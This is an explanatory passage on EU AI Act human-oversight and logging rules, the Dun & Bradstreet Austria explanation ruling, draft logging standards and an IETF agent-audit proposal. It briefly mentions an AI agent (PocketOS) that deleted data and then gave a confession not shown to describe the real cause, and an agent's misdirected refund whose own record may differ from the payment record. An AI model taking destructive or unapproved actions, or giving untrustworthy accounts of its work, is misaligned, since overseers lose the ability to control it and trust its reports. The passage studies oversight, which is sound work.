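Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, to interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

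Logs record events, so they give only indirect evidence of these abilities. A logged override is good evidence that a person could reverse the system's decision on that occasion. A year without overrides proves little, since the system may have been right. A certificate can prove that Adler attended a course on automation bias, but someone who knows about the bias can still approve the system's outputs without checking them.

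Before selling a system, a provider could test how well people can oversee it. It might give 50 people similar to the intended overseers 200 cases each, including 20 known errors, and report how many errors they caught using the real screen at a realistic pace. This would show what such overseers can usually do with the system, but not whether one of them understood a particular case. Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

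One reason to leave the method open is that radiologists and recruiters need different kinds of oversight. Another is that if the law prescribed a field such as "reviewer understood: yes/no", reviewers would mostly enter "yes" whether or not they had understood. But the flexibility makes it easier for a company to present training certificates and a stop button as proof of effective oversight, and harder for an authority to explain why they aren't enough.

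### Why a log is not an explanation

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what a person in her position is entitled to know.

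The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought this required at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding year, so that CK could check the company's answer.

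The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

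An invented scoring rule shows the difference. An applicant's score is:

score = 70 + 2 × (years at current address) − 15 × (unpaid bills)

The company refuses anyone who scores below 60. An applicant with one year at the address and one unpaid bill scores 70 + 2 − 15 = 57. The log might contain two inputs, a version number, the score and the word "refused". An explanation would include that the score was three points below the minimum, that it would have been 72 without the unpaid bill, and that it would have been 61 with three years at the address. An applicant who had paid the bill would then know what to contest.

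With a formula this simple, the company can calculate the alternatives exactly. If a language model had made the decision, the company would have to run it many times with one input changed, and could report only how often the result changed. Asking the model for its reasons would be easier but would not by itself meet the Court's standard. The PocketOS agent's confession was concise and intelligible, but nobody has established that it describes what caused the deletion.

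CK's case also shows why the log is still needed. The Vienna court pointed out that the score she received contradicted the company's real assessment of her, and worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them. The Court of Justice held that the company would have to explain any such difference. If a company claims that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may have. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An applicant might receive a three-sentence explanation, which a judge could check against the formula and the log.

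An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the explanation given to CK was inadequate. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, so a log kept for only six months would have been deleted long before then.

### When a person made the final decision

The right in CK's case applies only to fully automated decisions, which is why Uber said that its staff had decided. Article 86 of the AI Act would make this defence less useful. For most kinds of Annex III system, if a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly harms someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The Article 86 right exists only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it mainly helps people whose cases involved a human decision.

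An honest answer under Article 86 might be: "The software recommended refusal, and a reviewer accepted the recommendation." That would tell the affected person whom to question, but the article doesn't require evidence that the reviewer read the file. The Act doesn't give the person the log either. Authorities can demand it from the provider, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text, notes that affected people can complain to them. The guide puts the maximum fine for most breaches by companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Because these authorities can impose consequences, they are closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than the outsiders OpenAI invited.

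The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

### What the draft standards would record

Companies will look to technical standards for the details that Article 12 leaves out. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that the international logging standard had reached its final draft and that CEN's was out for comment. CEN's listings give publication dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. If the EU then cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to it meets the matching legal requirement. Unlike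 the English presumption that computers work properly, this one concerns the system's design and is not evidence that any log entry is true.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes log entries with a time, source, event type, content and severity level. Entries can record user overrides and human approvals of transactions, and people can add notes. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists the required information as details of errors, how the system handled them, and context such as times, components and, where privacy permits, user IDs. That list does not include the reason for an ordinary decision or what an approver saw.

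The definition of an event in CEN's draft includes an expected change that does not happen. A provider could therefore log a missing approval as an event, so an investigator wouldn't have to infer it from a gap in the log.

A proposal from the internet's standards community deals with agents more directly. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. It is a first draft, not a standard, and the May version was due to expire on 19 November 2026. It proposes four kinds of record:

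- *Interaction records* cover prompts, answers, approvals and refusals.
- *Action records* cover what an agent did to an outside system, and on whose behalf.
- *Delegation records* cover one party giving authority to another, with its limits.
- *Authorization transition records* cover changes in what an agent may do.

The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, and shared identifiers link them. For the misdirected refund, the payment provider's record would describe the request as it arrived, whatever the agent had written about it. The record of a permission change also has a "trigger" field, which could show whether the change came from Adler's approval or a standing rule.

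The draft's example of an approval is less helpful. It records that a user widened an agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. A similar record for the shop would show that Adler had allowed the agent to pay refunds, but not that Adler had agreed to pay customer 7714. The examples also have no field for a reason or for the screen that the user saw. Kuehlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders, so later versions could add these fields. They acknowledge that the design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator who controls every role.

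### What fuller records cost

Nearly every missing field would contain personal data. The GDPR, which still applies alongside the AI Act, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A company therefore can't use Article 12 of the AI Act to justify recording everything.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that agent records reveal what users wanted, what data the agent handled and sometimes how it reasoned. The identifiers that let an auditor trace a refund from the request to the bank also let others track a customer across services. Even a record with no content shows when an interaction took place.

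They propose storing only a hash in the shared log and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control. The company can then delete the content without breaking the chain of hashes. But short content is easy to guess from its hash. There are only 10,000 four-digit customer numbers, so a computer can hash them all in under a second and find the match. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret. Once the company has deleted the content, the hash can't show what it was.

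The biometric rule requires the system to keep input data only for searches that led to a match. Police therefore do not have to store the face of everyone who walked past a camera, but nobody can later check whether the system missed people on the watchlist. A count of the faces scanned would at least let an auditor calculate how often the system produces false matches, without identifying anyone.

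Records of human oversight are usually also records of an employee's work. To prove that Adler reviewed a refund properly, the shop might log how long Adler took, which pages Adler opened and how often Adler refused. A manager could use the same figures to demand faster work, as Debby Day says her bosses at Cigna did. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this gives them little power to object. An AI system that scored reviewers' attention could be high-risk, since Annex III includes systems that monitor workers' performance.

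Recording more can protect the employee as well as the customer. With only the six-line log, Adler cannot prove that the approval screen left out the customer number. Patients who suspect that nobody read their file are in a similar position, and the review times ProPublica reported gave them evidence they could not have gathered themselves.

The conflict is smaller if the shop records what it showed Adler rather than monitoring Adler. A saved copy of the approval screen contains data the shop already holds, whereas eye tracking is far more intrusive and was unreliable in the coding experiment. The shop could collect review times for the whole team and release an individual's figures only to someone investigating a specific complaint. That would make it harder to spot a careless reviewer early, which the shop might accept for €240 refunds but a hospital might not for cancer scans.
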